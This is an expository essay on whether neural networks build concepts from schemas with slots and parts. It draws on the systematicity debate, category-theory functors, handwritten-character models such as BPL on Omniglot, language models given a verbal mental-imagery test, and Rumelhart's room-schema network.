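# How neural networks may build concepts from simpler schemas, and what category theory adds

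## Concepts, schemas and composition

A concept is what a person or a network uses to treat many different things as instances of one kind. Someone with the concept of buying, for example, recognises buying an apple at a market stall, ordering a sofa online and taking over a rival company as purchases. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what concepts consist of. In one family of theories, a concept is a schema, which is a reusable pattern with slots, relations between the slots, and limits on what can fill them. In these theories, complex schemas consist of simpler ones, as a sentence consists of phrases. Researchers have asked since the 1980s whether artificial neural networks can form concepts in this way, and some now use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies composition, to state the question precisely.

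### The parts of a schema

The schema for buying has slots for a buyer, a seller, goods and a sum of money. Relations connect these slots: the buyer gives the seller the money in return for the goods. The schema also limits what can fill the slots. The buyer, for example, has to be a person or an organisation that can own things.

Many slots have a default value, which applies until more specific information replaces it. A reader who learns only that Maria bought a sofa will assume that the seller was a shop. If the reader then learns that she bought it from her brother, the brother replaces the shop as the seller and the other slots keep their values.

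The schema for buying also contains other schemas. Giving has three slots (a giver, a gift and a receiver), and a purchase contains giving twice, with the buyer as giver of the money and receiver of the goods. Someone who already understands giving only has to learn how the two copies fit together. Without that fit there is no sale, since two unrelated gifts among four people contain the same pieces.

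In *The Schema Spectrum*, Samiei, Precup and Richards trace the psychological use of "schema" to Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops. A child with a schema for dogs may call any furry four-legged animal a dog. Piaget used "assimilation" for fitting experience to a schema in this way, and "accommodation" for revising the schema, as when the child learns to tell cats from dogs. In 1932, Frederic Bartlett applied the idea to memory. He found that European readers of an indigenous North American story remembered its characters fishing, although in the text they hunted seals. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) turned the idea into a data structure for computers, which he called a frame and placed in Bartlett's tradition. A frame has slots, conditions on what can fill each slot, and defaults that new facts can replace. The slots are usually filled by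 smaller frames. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson then wrote schemas for sequences of events, called scripts. Their restaurant script covers being seated, ordering, eating and paying. A program that used such scripts could read that a man had ordered food and infer that he had probably paid.

Minsky admitted that he had left a large gap by writing as though it were obvious how a filler attaches to its slot. A conventional program can attach the two by storing the filler's memory address in the slot. A neural network has no such addresses, so anyone who claims to have found schemas in one must explain how fillers attach to slots.

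Schemas compete with other accounts of concepts. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, sorts the theories into four families, each with its own mathematics. Definitional theories, the oldest, define a concept by the properties that all its instances share, which yields a hierarchy from specific to general (a lattice). Similarity theories represent instances as points in a space, with members of a kind close together. Functional theories describe a kind by how its instances vary, as a curved surface in such a space, and invariance theories by what stays the same under a group of transformations. Definitional theories have trouble explaining typicality effects, such as why people are slower and less reliable at classifying an eel as a fish than they are with a trout, though both meet the definition. Schemas can accommodate that result,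 since an eel overrides more of the fish schema's defaults. They can also be combined with the other theories. For instance, similarity might determine what can fill a slot, while the schema specifies how the slots are related.

### What a network holds

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, a number that measures how strongly the unit is on at that moment, and each connection has a weight, a number that scales whatever passes along it. Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986), write the input to unit *j* as

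net*ⱼ* = Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢⱼaᵢ* + *eⱼ*

Here *aᵢ* is the activation of unit *i*, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight on the connection from *i* to *j*, and *eⱼ* is any input from outside the network. Suppose two units with activations 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 0.8 and −0.4, with no outside input. The third unit receives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so its activation rises. Activations change with every input, but weights change only when the network learns.

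The activations of a group of units form a list of numbers, or vector, and researchers usually mean such vectors when they speak of a network's internal representations. This is also true of current language models, which are based on a design called the transformer. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Frege to ChatGPT* that a transformer keeps a vector for each word or piece of a word in its input. A mechanism called attention controls how much each position takes from the others, and the model learns what information to move during training rather than having the designer specify it.

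Rumelhart and colleagues looked for schemas in the behaviour of the network as a whole. They rejected the simplest proposal, which gives each schema its own unit. A single unit can register how well the input fits some pattern, but it has no slots or defaults, and units in their networks stood for much smaller things than rooms or birthday parties.

### Symbolic and distributed representation

In a symbolic representation, a whole contains separate tokens of its parts, which rules can move and copy. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), illustrate this with two machines that both infer A from "A and B". The first writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. The string "A&B" literally contains the string "A", and the rule works on any expression of that form, however long P and Q are. The second machine is a small network in which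 a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The "A&B" node does not contain the "A" node; only its label has parts, and the label is there for the human reader. Renaming the nodes therefore leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the first machine does.

A distributed representation encodes each item as a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many items. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations* (1986), contrast it with a local representation, which uses one unit per item. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from the units in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern uses many of the same units, so the network also predicts that gorillas like onions, without a separate generalisation step. If it later learns that gibbons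 and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections change the connections from the units that all apes share, and the liking for onions becomes tied to what distinguishes chimpanzees from other apes.

Hinton and colleagues advised against treating symbolic and distributed representation as rival theories of the mind. They regarded distributed patterns as one way to implement structured schemes, such as semantic networks (graphs of concepts joined by labelled links), in parallel hardware. But they added that the hardware contributes properties of its own, including automatic generalisation, so describing the network in terms of schemas may capture only the coarse features of what it does.

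They also saw that the pattern for a whole cannot simply be the sum of the patterns for its parts, because addition ignores order, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would have the same pattern. Their solution was to combine each part with its role before adding, a step now called binding.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, arguing from the opposite side, made the related point that spreading an item over a thousand units gives it a thousand physical pieces, but those pieces need not mean anything. For composition, a pattern's pieces count as parts only if they are themselves representations. Whether a representation is local or distributed is therefore a separate question from whether it has meaningful parts.

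### The systematicity argument

Compositionality is the property that the meaning of a whole follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. It is attractive as a theory of the mind because it explains how people can understand new sentences by knowing the words and the ways of combining them. Fodor and Pylyshyn used it to argue against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks.

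They could have started from the apparently unlimited number of sentences a speaker can understand. Connectionists were free to deny that premise, since nobody ever produces more than finitely many. So Fodor and Pylyshyn chose a more modest one, systematicity, which is the fact that some abilities come together. A tourist with a phrase book can learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's. Native speakers do not have gaps like that. The argument then runs:

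1. Thought is systematic. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. To think a thought is to be in a state that represents something, as connectionists agree.
3. The only available explanation of why these abilities come together is that the two mental representations consist of the same parts, differently arranged.
4. Representations in a connectionist network cause one another but have no parts of that kind.
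5. Therefore the mind, at the level at which it represents things, is not a connectionist network.

The argument depends mostly on the explanatory premise, which Fodor and Pylyshyn defend partly by showing how an alternative fails. Suppose the thought that John loves the girl is a set of three features, "John-as-agent", "loves" and "the-girl-as-patient". If "John-as-agent" is a single indivisible feature, it is no more related to "John-as-patient" than to "has a handle", and nothing explains why a mind that has one should have the other. The example counts against indivisible features, but it does not show that every possible network has the same problem. The claim that no other explanation was available described the field as it stood in 1988.

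*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) sets out a dilemma for defenders of networks. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind, but if it explains systematicity by implementing a symbolic system, it offers no alternative to the symbolic theory. Russin and colleagues review the main replies. Paul Smolensky built networks with internal compositional structure that did not merely copy the symbolic design. Robert Hadley observed that one can program a symbolic system to be unsystematic, so it is unfair to demand that a network be systematic by necessity. David Chalmers argued that the reasoning proves too much. Everyone in the dispute accepts that a network can implement a symbolic machine, but the premise about networks makes no exception for this case, so it would imply that the symbolic machine lacks systematicity too.

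Chalmers's objection shows that Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion does not hold for all networks. A narrower challenge remains, because connecting units together does not by itself guarantee systematicity. If a network is systematic, something about its training or internal organisation has to explain why. Russin and colleagues judged in 2024 that some modern networks plausibly match the human behaviour, though many still failed to. However, Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about more than behaviour.

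### Composition in category theory

Much of this argument depends on whether one structure (thoughts, sentences, scenes) carries over into another (brain states, activations). Category theory has exact terms for describing this. A category is a collection of objects and arrows in which arrows that meet end to end can be composed. *What is category theory to cognitive science?* (Phillips, 2022) uses the example of three people, Ann, Bob and Cal, listed from shortest to tallest. The people are the objects, and an arrow runs from one person to another when the first is no taller than the second. The arrow from Ann to Bob and the arrow from Bob to Cal compose into an arrow from Ann to Cal. Each person also has an identity arrow to themselves, since nobody is taller than themselves, which makes six arrows.

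Two rules complete the definition. Composing with an identity arrow changes nothing, and in a chain of three arrows, composing either adjacent pair first gives the same result. If *g* ∘ *f* means "*f*, then *g*", the second rule is *h* ∘ (*g* ∘ *f*) = (*h* ∘ *g*) ∘ *f*.

A diagram of arrows commutes if all paths from one point to another give the same result. Every diagram made from the six height arrows commutes, because there is never more than one arrow from one person to another. A diagram can fail to commute if each arrow is instead a stated height difference in centimetres, with one arrow for every number somebody might state, and arrows compose by addition. An arrow of +10 from Ann to Bob and one of +15 from Bob to Cal then compose to +25. The triangle commutes if the direct arrow from Ann to Cal is also +25, but not if it is +20, in which case somebody has measured wrongly.

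A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves identities and composition. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it satisfies

*F*(*g* ∘ *f*) = *F*(*g*) ∘ *F*(*f*)

The second category has a single unit in a network as its only object, and its arrows are changes in that unit's activation, again composed by addition. A map that divides every height difference by 100 is a functor because it preserves addition. For example, +10 and +15 become +0.10 and +0.15, which add up to +0.25, the image of +25. A map that squares every number is not a functor, because 10 and 15 become 100 and 225, which add up to 325, while 25 becomes 625.

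Phillips proposes functors as the mathematical form of compositional representation, and connects them with a passage in Fodor and Pylyshyn about how symbols might exist in a brain. They describe a map *F* from expressions to brain states with the rule

*F*(P&Q) = *B*(*F*(P), *F*(Q))

where *B* is some physical relation between two states. For the expression (A&B)&C the rule applies twice and gives *B*(*B*(*F*(A), *F*(B)), *F*(C)). The same relation joins the parts at every level, and so the brain state has the structure of the expression. Phillips draws a simpler case as a square. One can follow "loves" from John to Mary among the words and then cross over to the concepts, or cross over first and follow the relation among the concepts, and the square commutes when both routes end in the same place. The theory's other tools include colimits, which glue objects together along shared parts,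 and string diagrams, which draw processes as boxes and wires.

The definition of a functor is easy to satisfy, however. A map that sends every height difference to zero change in activation preserves identities and composition, because zero plus zero is zero. But the unit then carries no information about height. Anyone who describes a network with a functor must also show that the functor preserves the distinctions that matter and that the network computes what the map describes.

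### Three claims about parts

The claim that a network "has" the schema for buying could be about the world, the network's behaviour or its internals. The claim about the world is that a purchase consists of two transfers with shared participants. The behavioural claim is that the network acts as if it used those parts, for example by correctly identifying who ends up with the goods in a sale between people it has never encountered. The internal claim is that the network's activations represent the buyer, the seller, the transfers and how they combine.

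Structure in what a thought represents does not establish structure in the internal state that represents it. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that a thought can have complex content while the state that represents it is simple. Classicists and connectionists could agree that the content "P and Q" has P as a part and still disagree about whether the state representing it has a part that represents P.

Good behaviour does not settle the matter either. Russin and colleagues illustrate this with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates make a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty meanings and a rule for combining them, while another might have memorised each sentence separately, and both would use the hundred sentences in the same way. To tell them apart, Evans suggested that an investigator could look for compositional structure in the speaker's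 internal states, or could introduce a new name in one sentence and check whether the speaker then understands it with the other nine predicates. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the second kind of test. Passing such a test rules out a bare list of memorised sentences, but it does not show what the speaker has instead.

Evidence for the internal claim has to come from inside the network, and it has to show that the patterns matching the parts also cause the network's behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn required this of the physical counterparts of symbols. A system that contained structured expressions but ran without regard to their structure would not meet the requirement. For the sofa, a researcher would need to find the pattern that marks Maria as buyer, replace it with the pattern for another person in that slot alone, and check that the network's output now gives that person as the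 sofa's owner and keeps the same seller. If the output does not change, "buyer" is only a label on the pattern, as "A&B" was on the node.

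## Letters built from pen strokes

A capital "E" consists of one upright line and three horizontal ones. People write it in many different ways, and type designers add versions that no one would write by hand. People can also learn a new letter after seeing it once. Because letters have few parts, vary widely and are learned quickly, they have become the standard example for theories in which concepts consist of simpler parts. Letters also allow fair experiments, because a researcher can show a person and a machine the same unfamiliar character and compare what each can do with it.

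### Learning "E" from one example

In *Compositionality*, Stuart Geman, a mathematician at Brown University, grants that a neural network can in theory reach the best possible performance on any classification task as the number of examples grows without limit. But most real tasks have too few examples for this result to apply. Yet a child who is ready can learn "E" from a single example, and can then find the letter in a cluttered scene in any colour, size, texture or orientation.

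Geman's explanation is that the child can already recognise line segments. The child still has to learn how four of them may be placed relative to one another, and one example provides much of that information. Geman also points to artificial classification tasks that contain no familiar parts. People find these nearly impossible to learn in a reasonable time, and computers may do better at them.

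The child acquires what he calls a composition rule, which lists constituents and the relations that must hold between them. For "E", it might require three horizontal segments of similar length whose left ends lie on a vertical segment. The rule specifies only relative positions, so it applies equally to a letter on a page and a letter on a billboard. Rules can also build on other rules, so that changes in brightness make up the edges of a line, lines make up letters, and letters make up words.

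The variety multiplies with each level. If a child knows ten ways a line segment can look and five acceptable ways to arrange the four segments of an "E", the rule covers 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 50,000 different Es, although the child has learned only fifteen things.

A rich set of rules allows many descriptions of the same marks, a problem linguists know from grammars. An "E" can also be described as an "F" with a stray line under it, or an "L" with two extra bars. Geman therefore attaches probabilities to each rule, specifying how likely each permitted combination of constituents is. Most of the rival descriptions can then be rejected because they contain at least one unlikely combination. To make the probabilities easy to learn, he allows each rule to refer to only one or a few attributes of its constituents. Geman's working hypothesis is that such simple rules can describe everyday categories,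 and he concedes that finding the most probable description of an image is provably very hard.

Geman also looks for support in the brain. Some recordings suggest that the neurons representing two parts become statistically dependent exactly when the parts belong to one composition. That would be a form of binding, though he calls the interpretation controversial.

The child's speed shows that learners bring strong expectations to a new letter. These expectations could come from reusable parts, but a network trained on many other alphabets would have expectations too. We can't tell from this argument alone which source is enough.

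### Letters as roles

Geman's rule for "E" is geometric, and type designers often break geometric rules. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had proposed describing letterforms by setting many parameters, such as widths and heights. Douglas Hofstadter replied in *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics* that no such set of parameters can capture what makes a shape count as a given letter. He compared the problem to results in mathematical logic.

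His alternative was a program that designs alphabets. McGraw and Hofstadter (1993), in *Letter Spirit*, define a letter as a set of interacting roles. For example, a "b" has a post on the left and a bowl on the right. A role is itself a concept with loose boundaries, so a bowl can be round, square or triangular. The shape that occupies a role in a given typeface is called its filler.

Each role has norms, which are much like the defaults of a schema. A filler can violate a norm and the letter will still be a "b", only a less typical one. The violations also define the typeface. If the bowl of the "b" is square, a designer who wants a consistent alphabet will make the bowls of "d", "p" and "q" square too. A letter thus keeps its identity in a new typeface because its roles stay the same while their fillers change. Different letters share a typeface when their roles are filled in the same manner.

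The same shape can have more than one set of roles. McGraw and Hofstadter give two for "b". In one, the post touches an open bowl in two places, and in the other it touches a closed loop in one place. Most adults educated in the United States think of "x" as two crossing slashes, whereas English children learn to write it as two small crescents that touch back to back. Both descriptions fit the written letter, so an investigator has to study the person as well as the letter to find out which parts that person uses.

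The Letter Spirit program works on a grid of three by seven points, where each letter is a choice from 56 short line segments. The finished program, described in Rehling and Hofstadter's *Letter Spirit*, has separate modules for drawing letters, recognising them and judging their style. To recognise a plain "b", the program first runs a routine that checks the overall shape and activates the node for "b". Activation then spreads to the nodes for the letter's two roles, "left post" and "right bowl". The program splits the shape into pieces, labels them with properties such as "tall" and "thin", and tries to match each piece to a role. If no match works, it joins pieces together or splits them differently, and after many failures it relaxes its standards for what counts as a post or a bowl.

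This module correctly named 93.5% of a large set of test letters, compared with 84.0% for literate people with no special knowledge of typefaces. Rehling and Hofstadter then gave the whole program five letters from each of five human-designed alphabets and had it draw the other 21. They judged all but about five of the 105 new letters easy to recognise. Around 30% were identical to the human designer's version, but every alphabet had a few letters with little of the intended style. Rehling and Hofstadter were judging their own program, and they declined to run a formal comparison with people because they thought such measurements were misleading for artistic creation.

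The programmers wrote the role definitions into Letter Spirit by hand. The program's success supports the idea that roles are enough to recognise and design letters on a small grid, but it does not explain how anyone learns the roles. The nodes for letters and roles form a small network, but it is a local representation, in which each node stands for one letter or role and has a label that the programmers supplied. A trained network does not come with such labels.

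Researchers have since tested trained networks on style alone. *Texture or Semantics?* (2025) asked 13 vision-language models, which accept both images and text, to name the font of a piece of text. GPT-4o was right about 25% of the time on the easier set and 12% on the harder one. The test requires knowing font names, so a model with a low score may still be able to recognize that two letters share a style.

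### Bayesian Program Learning

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, built a model that learns its parts from recordings of people writing. In Bayesian Program Learning, or BPL, the concept of a character is a small program for drawing it. The program contains random choices, so each run produces a slightly different drawing. BPL invents and draws a character in six steps:

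1. It chooses how many strokes the character has and how many sub-strokes are in each. A stroke lasts from pressing the pen down to lifting it, and sub-strokes are the simpler movements within it, separated by brief pauses.
2. It assembles each stroke from a library of basic movements, where the choice of one movement affects the probabilities for the next.
3. It turns the movements into definite curves by setting their size and control points.
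4. It chooses a relation between each stroke and the earlier ones. A stroke can start at the beginning of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently.
5. For a particular drawing, it adds motor noise (small errors like those of a human hand) to the curves, picks exact starting points, and stretches or shifts the whole character.
6. It lays ink along the curves and converts the result to black and white pixels.

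The first four steps define the character, and the last two produce one instance of it. The relation chosen in step 4 can change which character results. For example, suppose a horizontal bar drawn from left to right is followed by a downward stroke. If the second stroke starts halfway along the bar, the two form a "T". If it starts at the beginning of the bar, they form the Greek letter Γ, and if it starts at the end, they form a squared-off "7". All three characters have the same strokes and differ only in where the strokes meet. Category theory can describe this kind of joining as a colimit.

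In symbols, the probability of a character ψ, a particular set of pen movements θ and an image *I* is

*P*(ψ, θ, *I*) = *P*(ψ) × *P*(θ | ψ) × *P*(*I* | θ)

The first factor measures how plausible the character is, the second how plausible these movements are as a way of writing it, and the third how well the movements explain the pixels. Lake and colleagues estimated the probabilities from images and pen recordings of characters in 30 alphabets.

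BPL is given only an image of a new character, so it has to infer the pen strokes that produced it. A fast search proposes several ways a pen could have traced the shape. The model adjusts the curves of the most promising ones and keeps a handful of the best as programs for drawing the character. To decide whether a second image shows the same character, it refits each program to the second image and calculates how probable that image is given the first. This probability is high if at least one set of strokes and relations explains both images without implausible distortion. A "T" with a crooked bar can still pass as a "T", because people often draw the bar crooked.

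### The scores of 2015

The tests used Omniglot, a dataset that Lake and colleagues collected for the purpose. It has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by hand 20 times. In the one-shot classification test, a person or model saw one image of a new character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, and BPL was wrong 3.3% of the time. Among the neural networks of the time, one designed to compare pairs of images had an error rate of 8.0%, and a standard image-recognition network had an error rate of 13.5%.

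Lake and colleagues also removed parts of BPL. Errors rose to 14.0% when they allowed only one stroke per character, and to 11.0% when they instead removed what the model had learned about how drawings of the same character vary.

In the drawing test, people and BPL each saw one example of a new character and drew nine more examples of it. Human judges then tried to identify which set the machine had drawn. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. With the one-stroke version, judges were right 65% of the time. When judges watched videos of the characters being drawn, they identified the machine 59% of the time, and 71% of the time when the model's stroke order and direction were random.

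These experiments show that BPL needs its parts to do well, but not that every successful learner needs them. The comparison with neural networks was uneven, since BPL learned from pen recordings while the networks learned from images alone. BPL also misses structure that people notice, such as symmetry, parallel lines and the optional bar across a "7".

### What neural networks have reached since

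Neural networks improved fastest at classification, partly because researchers made the task easier. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed three years of results and found that many researchers had drawn the 20 candidates from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart. The prototypical network, a well-known method, had an error rate of 4.0% on this version and 13.7% when Lake and colleagues retrained it for the original test. Many researchers had also enlarged the training set by rotating every character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treating the results as new characters.

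*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) closed the gap on the original test. Its network divides each of two images into a grid of 256 patches. It uses attention to relate the patches within each image, then across the two images, and then estimates the probability that both show the same character. Its error rate was 2.5% without rotated copies. Polis and Ilin also report a perfect score, but they got it by matching all 20 test images in each round at once, using the fact that each showed a different character.

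The amount of background training makes a large difference to these error rates from the original test. The columns marked "rotated" include the rotated copies.

| Learner | 30 alphabets | 30, rotated | 5 alphabets | 5, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | – | 4.2% | – |
| Standard image network (2015) | 13.5% | – | 23.2% | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 6.0% | 30.1% | – |
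| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 1.8% | 21.0% | 4.9% |

Most people can read only one or a few alphabets, so the columns for five alphabets are closer to human experience. In those columns, BPL has a large advantage, but it shrinks to less than one percentage point once the attention network also trains on rotated copies. Built-in strokes therefore seem to greatly reduce the training needed, but a network can do without them if it has enough varied examples. By 2022, Sun, Tu and Guyon considered the classification task nearly solved, so in *OmniPrint* they made a harder replacement from printed characters.

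Polis and Ilin also examined their network's attention between images. When two people had drawn the same character differently, the attention tended to connect the corresponding strokes, although nothing in the training identified strokes. This hints that the network represents parts internally, but Polis and Ilin only displayed the connections and did not change them to see whether the network's answer changed as well. On photographs, the attention connected similar textures more than corresponding parts of objects.

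Researchers put much less effort into generating characters and dividing them into strokes. The 2019 review found that networks often drew new examples with blurred strokes, or with too much or too little variation. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (Feinman and Lake, 2020) lists nine models besides BPL that researchers had tried on Omniglot. They had tried only one of these on dividing characters into strokes.

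Feinman and Lake's own model keeps the overall procedure of BPL but replaces its probability tables with neural networks. One network sets where the next stroke starts, another generates its path, and a third determines whether the character is finished. A conventional program draws each stroke on a canvas, which the networks take as input before continuing. The model's classification error rate was 5.7%. It divided simple characters into the same strokes as people did, and where people wrote a character in different ways, its answers also varied. Feinman and Lake assessed the strokes and the new drawings by eye and left tests with human judges for later.

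Feinman and Lake built strokes into this model but left its networks to learn the relations between strokes from the data, without BPL's explicit options such as "starts at the end of". The model had the right strokes but joined them less reliably, and in some drawings strokes that should meet did not quite touch. The looser design also helped the model invent characters closer to real ones than those sampled directly from BPL's basic probabilities. Their earlier comparison, *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models* (2020), found that generic networks tended to produce near copies of their training characters, whereas the hybrid with the most explicit parts generalised best to characters it had not seen.

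Other researchers gave their networks less help. *Bridging Neural and Symbolic Representations with Transitional Dictionary Learning* (2023) describes a network that represents images with reusable parts. On 260 Omniglot characters, many of these parts were lines and curves that looked like human strokes, again judged by eye. In *Learning to Infer Generative Template Programs for Visual Concepts* (2024), networks take characters as input and write short drawing programs, with commands for lowering and lifting the pen. These programs capture most Omniglot characters, but not some very complex ones. The strokes are explicit in the programs because the researchers supplied a language of pen commands.

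A 2024 result shows that a model can pass a test of drawing like a person without representing strokes. In *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, Zou and Kurtz cover the ink of a single character with a few fuzzy ellipses and treat each ellipse as a part. An ellipse describes where ink tends to be but contains no information about how the pen moved. They generate new ink from the ellipses and train a small network on the resulting images, using no other alphabets and no pen recordings. Human judges found the model's characters broadly indistinguishable from those people had made. It classified characters well, but not as well as the best models. Zou and Kurtz did not test whether it could recover the strokes and their order, which would expose the difference, because they considered that task less central to the challenge.

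Scores for generation also depend on which characters the researchers hold back. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) and *Latent Representation Matters* (2024) both compare people and networks at drawing from one example. For Omniglot, both papers train networks on every alphabet and hold back only three characters from each. A network trained on the rest of an alphabet has already learned from examples of its style, so success here is weaker evidence than success on an entirely new alphabet.

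### Letters in words only

A language model can take a version of the test without being shown a picture. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) adapts a 1989 experiment on mental imagery by the psychologists Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah. In one item, the subject imagines a capital "D", rotates it 90 degrees to the left, and attaches a capital "J" to the bottom centre. The result looks like an umbrella. In a new item, two lowercase "o"s touch side by side, with a third on top and a "v" below. The result could be an ice cream, some balloons or a bunch of flowers.

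Of the 60 items, 12 came from the original study and 48 were new. A hundred people each listened to recordings of 15 items and answered without drawing anything. The models received the instructions as text. Since many items have several reasonable answers, 376 other people looked at a picture of the intended shape and rated how well it represented each answer, from 1 to 5. McCarty and Morales also rated all the answers, and their ratings made up half of the final score.

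People averaged 2.85, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65 and OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3-Pro averaged 3.35 and 3.31. McCarty and Morales say o3 also beat people, with 3.13, but that difference misses the threshold they had set to correct for multiple comparisons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.65, not significantly different from people. Only people ever replied that they did not know, in 54 cases.

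Two variations of the experiment give evidence about how the models did the task. GPT-5's score fell from 3.35 to 2.04 when it could do only minimal reasoning in text before answering, and intermediate amounts of reasoning produced scores in between. The model o3 did worse, at 2.77, when it used an image generator to draw each step. McCarty and Morales conclude that the models probably solved the task by manipulating language, and that mental imagery may not require anything like a picture. They consider three explanations. The model may use knowledge about shapes learned from text alone, use verbal knowledge enriched by training on images, or form something like an internal picture.

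The new items make it unlikely that the models had simply memorised the answers, and no model solved all 12 of the old ones. To get from a "D" and a "J" to an umbrella, a system has to account, at least in effect, for the rotation and the point of attachment. But the scores are compatible with very different internal processes. A model could represent the arrangement in its activations, or it could write out the position of each piece in its reasoning and use that text to find the answer. It could also rely on a looser association between a dome, a hook and umbrellas, which would fail on items where the same pieces have to go in different places, as the post and bowl do in "b" and "d". The poor results with generated images do not rule out an internal picture, because o3 relied on an external image generator, and image generators often make mistakes when combining parts.

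To decide between these possibilities, researchers would have to examine and change the activations, which outsiders cannot do with the models that scored highest. McCarty and Morales tested four models with public weights, but all scored below people. Qwen 3, which reads only text, averaged 1.58, and the related Qwen 3 VL, which also takes images, averaged 1.99. The difference was not statistically significant, so researchers cannot tell from it whether training on images helps.

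## Room schemas that emerge from connection weights

Most of the letter models that recovered pen strokes had strokes or pen commands built in. By contrast, the 1986 room network built by Rumelhart and colleagues has units for an oven and a bed, but no unit for a kitchen or a bedroom and no stored list of what a kitchen contains. They argued that it still has a kitchen schema, because activating the oven unit is enough to make the network activate the units for other things found in a kitchen.

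### From room descriptions to weights

Rumelhart and colleagues chose 40 descriptors, which included furniture, appliances, parts of the building and five sizes from "very small" to "very large". They asked two people to imagine an office and say whether each descriptor applied to it. They did the same for a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom, then started again with another office, until they had 16 descriptions of each type of room, or 80 in total.

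Each descriptor became one unit. The network could have learned its weights from the 80 descriptions, but Rumelhart and colleagues calculated them directly from how often items occurred together:

*wᵢⱼ* = ln [ *P*(both) × *P*(neither) / (*P*(only *i*) × *P*(only *j*)) ]

The weight between two items is positive if they tend to be present or absent together, negative if one tends to replace the other, and zero if they are independent. It is the same in both directions. In an invented example, 14 of the 80 rooms have both an oven and a sink, 48 have neither, 2 have only the oven and 16 have only the sink. The weight is then ln(14 × 48 / (2 × 16)) = ln 21, or about 3.0. Each unit also has a bias, a constant input that reflects how common the item is. With ovens in 16 rooms and missing from 64, the oven's bias is ln(16/64), or about −1.4, so the unit stays off unless other units turn it on.

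Rumelhart and colleagues described this as a quick way to get data for an example rather than a formal experiment, and they altered the data slightly to bring out certain points. The network therefore shows what weights of this kind can do, but it is weak evidence about how people store their knowledge of rooms.

### Settling into a kitchen

To run the network, Rumelhart and colleagues held the "ceiling" unit and one other unit on and left the rest free to change. The program repeatedly picked a unit at random and computed its net input. If the input was positive, the unit's activation moved towards 1, and otherwise it moved towards 0.

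With the "oven" unit held on, the coffee cup came on weakly, followed by the sink and the refrigerator. The network then added the descriptor "small", a toaster and a coffeepot. It stopped changing once it also had walls, a window, drapes, a telephone, a clock, a stove and a cupboard, completing a typical kitchen. Starting with a desk, a bathtub, a sofa or a bed produced a typical office, bathroom, living room or bedroom. Forty units have 2⁴⁰ on-off combinations, about a trillion, but from any single descriptor the network always ended in one of these five rooms.

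Rumelhart and colleagues explain this with a goodness function, which measures how well a state of the network satisfies all the weights and inputs at once:

*G* = Σ*ᵢ*₍<*ⱼ*₎ *wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ* + Σ*ᵢ* *eᵢaᵢ*

The first sum counts each pair of units once. When both units in a pair are on, the pair raises the goodness if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The second sum adds the input *eᵢ*, which here includes the unit's bias, for every active unit.

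A network of three units, with numbers invented for illustration, is enough to show how this works. The units stand for oven, refrigerator and bed, and each is either on or off. The weight between oven and refrigerator is +3, the weight between bed and each of the other two is −3, and every unit has a bias of −1. The oven unit is held on.

| Units on | From weights | From biases | Goodness | What happens next |
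|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven | 0 | −1 | −1 | Refrigerator switches on |
| Oven, bed | −3 | −2 | −5 | Bed switches off |
| Oven, refrigerator, bed | 3 − 3 − 3 = −3 | −3 | −6 | Refrigerator or bed switches off |
| Oven, refrigerator | +3 | −2 | +1 | Nothing changes |

Suppose the network starts with the oven and the bed on. The bed receives −3 from the oven and −1 from its bias, a net input of −4, so it switches off and the goodness rises from −5 to −1. The refrigerator's net input is now 3 − 1 = 2, so it switches on and the goodness rises to 1. This state is stable because the bed's net input is now −3 − 3 − 1 = −7, which keeps it off, and the refrigerator's is still 2, which keeps it on.

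In each step, the goodness rose by exactly the size of the unit's net input, which is why it never falls, even though no unit receives the total as input. The physicist John Hopfield proved in 1982 that this holds for networks whose weights are the same in both directions and whose units change one at a time.

The network settles at a peak in goodness near its starting point, even when there is a higher one elsewhere. For example, if nothing holds the oven on, having all three units off is also stable, with a goodness of 0, because each unit then receives only its bias of −1.

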